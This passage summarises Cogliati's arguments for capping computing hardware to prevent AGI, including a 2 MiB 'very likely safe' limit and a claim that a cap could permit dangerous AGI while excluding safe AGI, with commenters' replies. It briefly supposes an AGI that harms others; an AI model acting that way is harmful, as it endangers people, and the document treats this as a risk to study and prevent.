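A limit this low would mean giving up nearly every phone, PC and server now in use, and governments would have to find and remove billions of them. Cogliati doesn't claim to know that it is necessary. His upper limit, based on simulating a whole brain, is around 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and a petabyte of storage, about 500 million times the 2 MiB he considers very likely safe. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, he complains that engineers can calculate how much uranium is safe to keep in one place, but nobody has a comparable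 calculation for computing power.

A higher cap would be less restrictive, but Cogliati argues in *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* that it could allow dangerous AGI while ruling out safe AGI. He expects an AGI that avoids harming others to need more hardware than one that doesn't, because it has more to work out, and the cap could fall between the two amounts. One commenter replied that an AGI built without knowing how to make it ethical would almost certainly be dangerous anyway, so a lower cap would sacrifice almost nothing. Another expected the extra hardware needed for ethics to shrink as researchers learn how to build it in.
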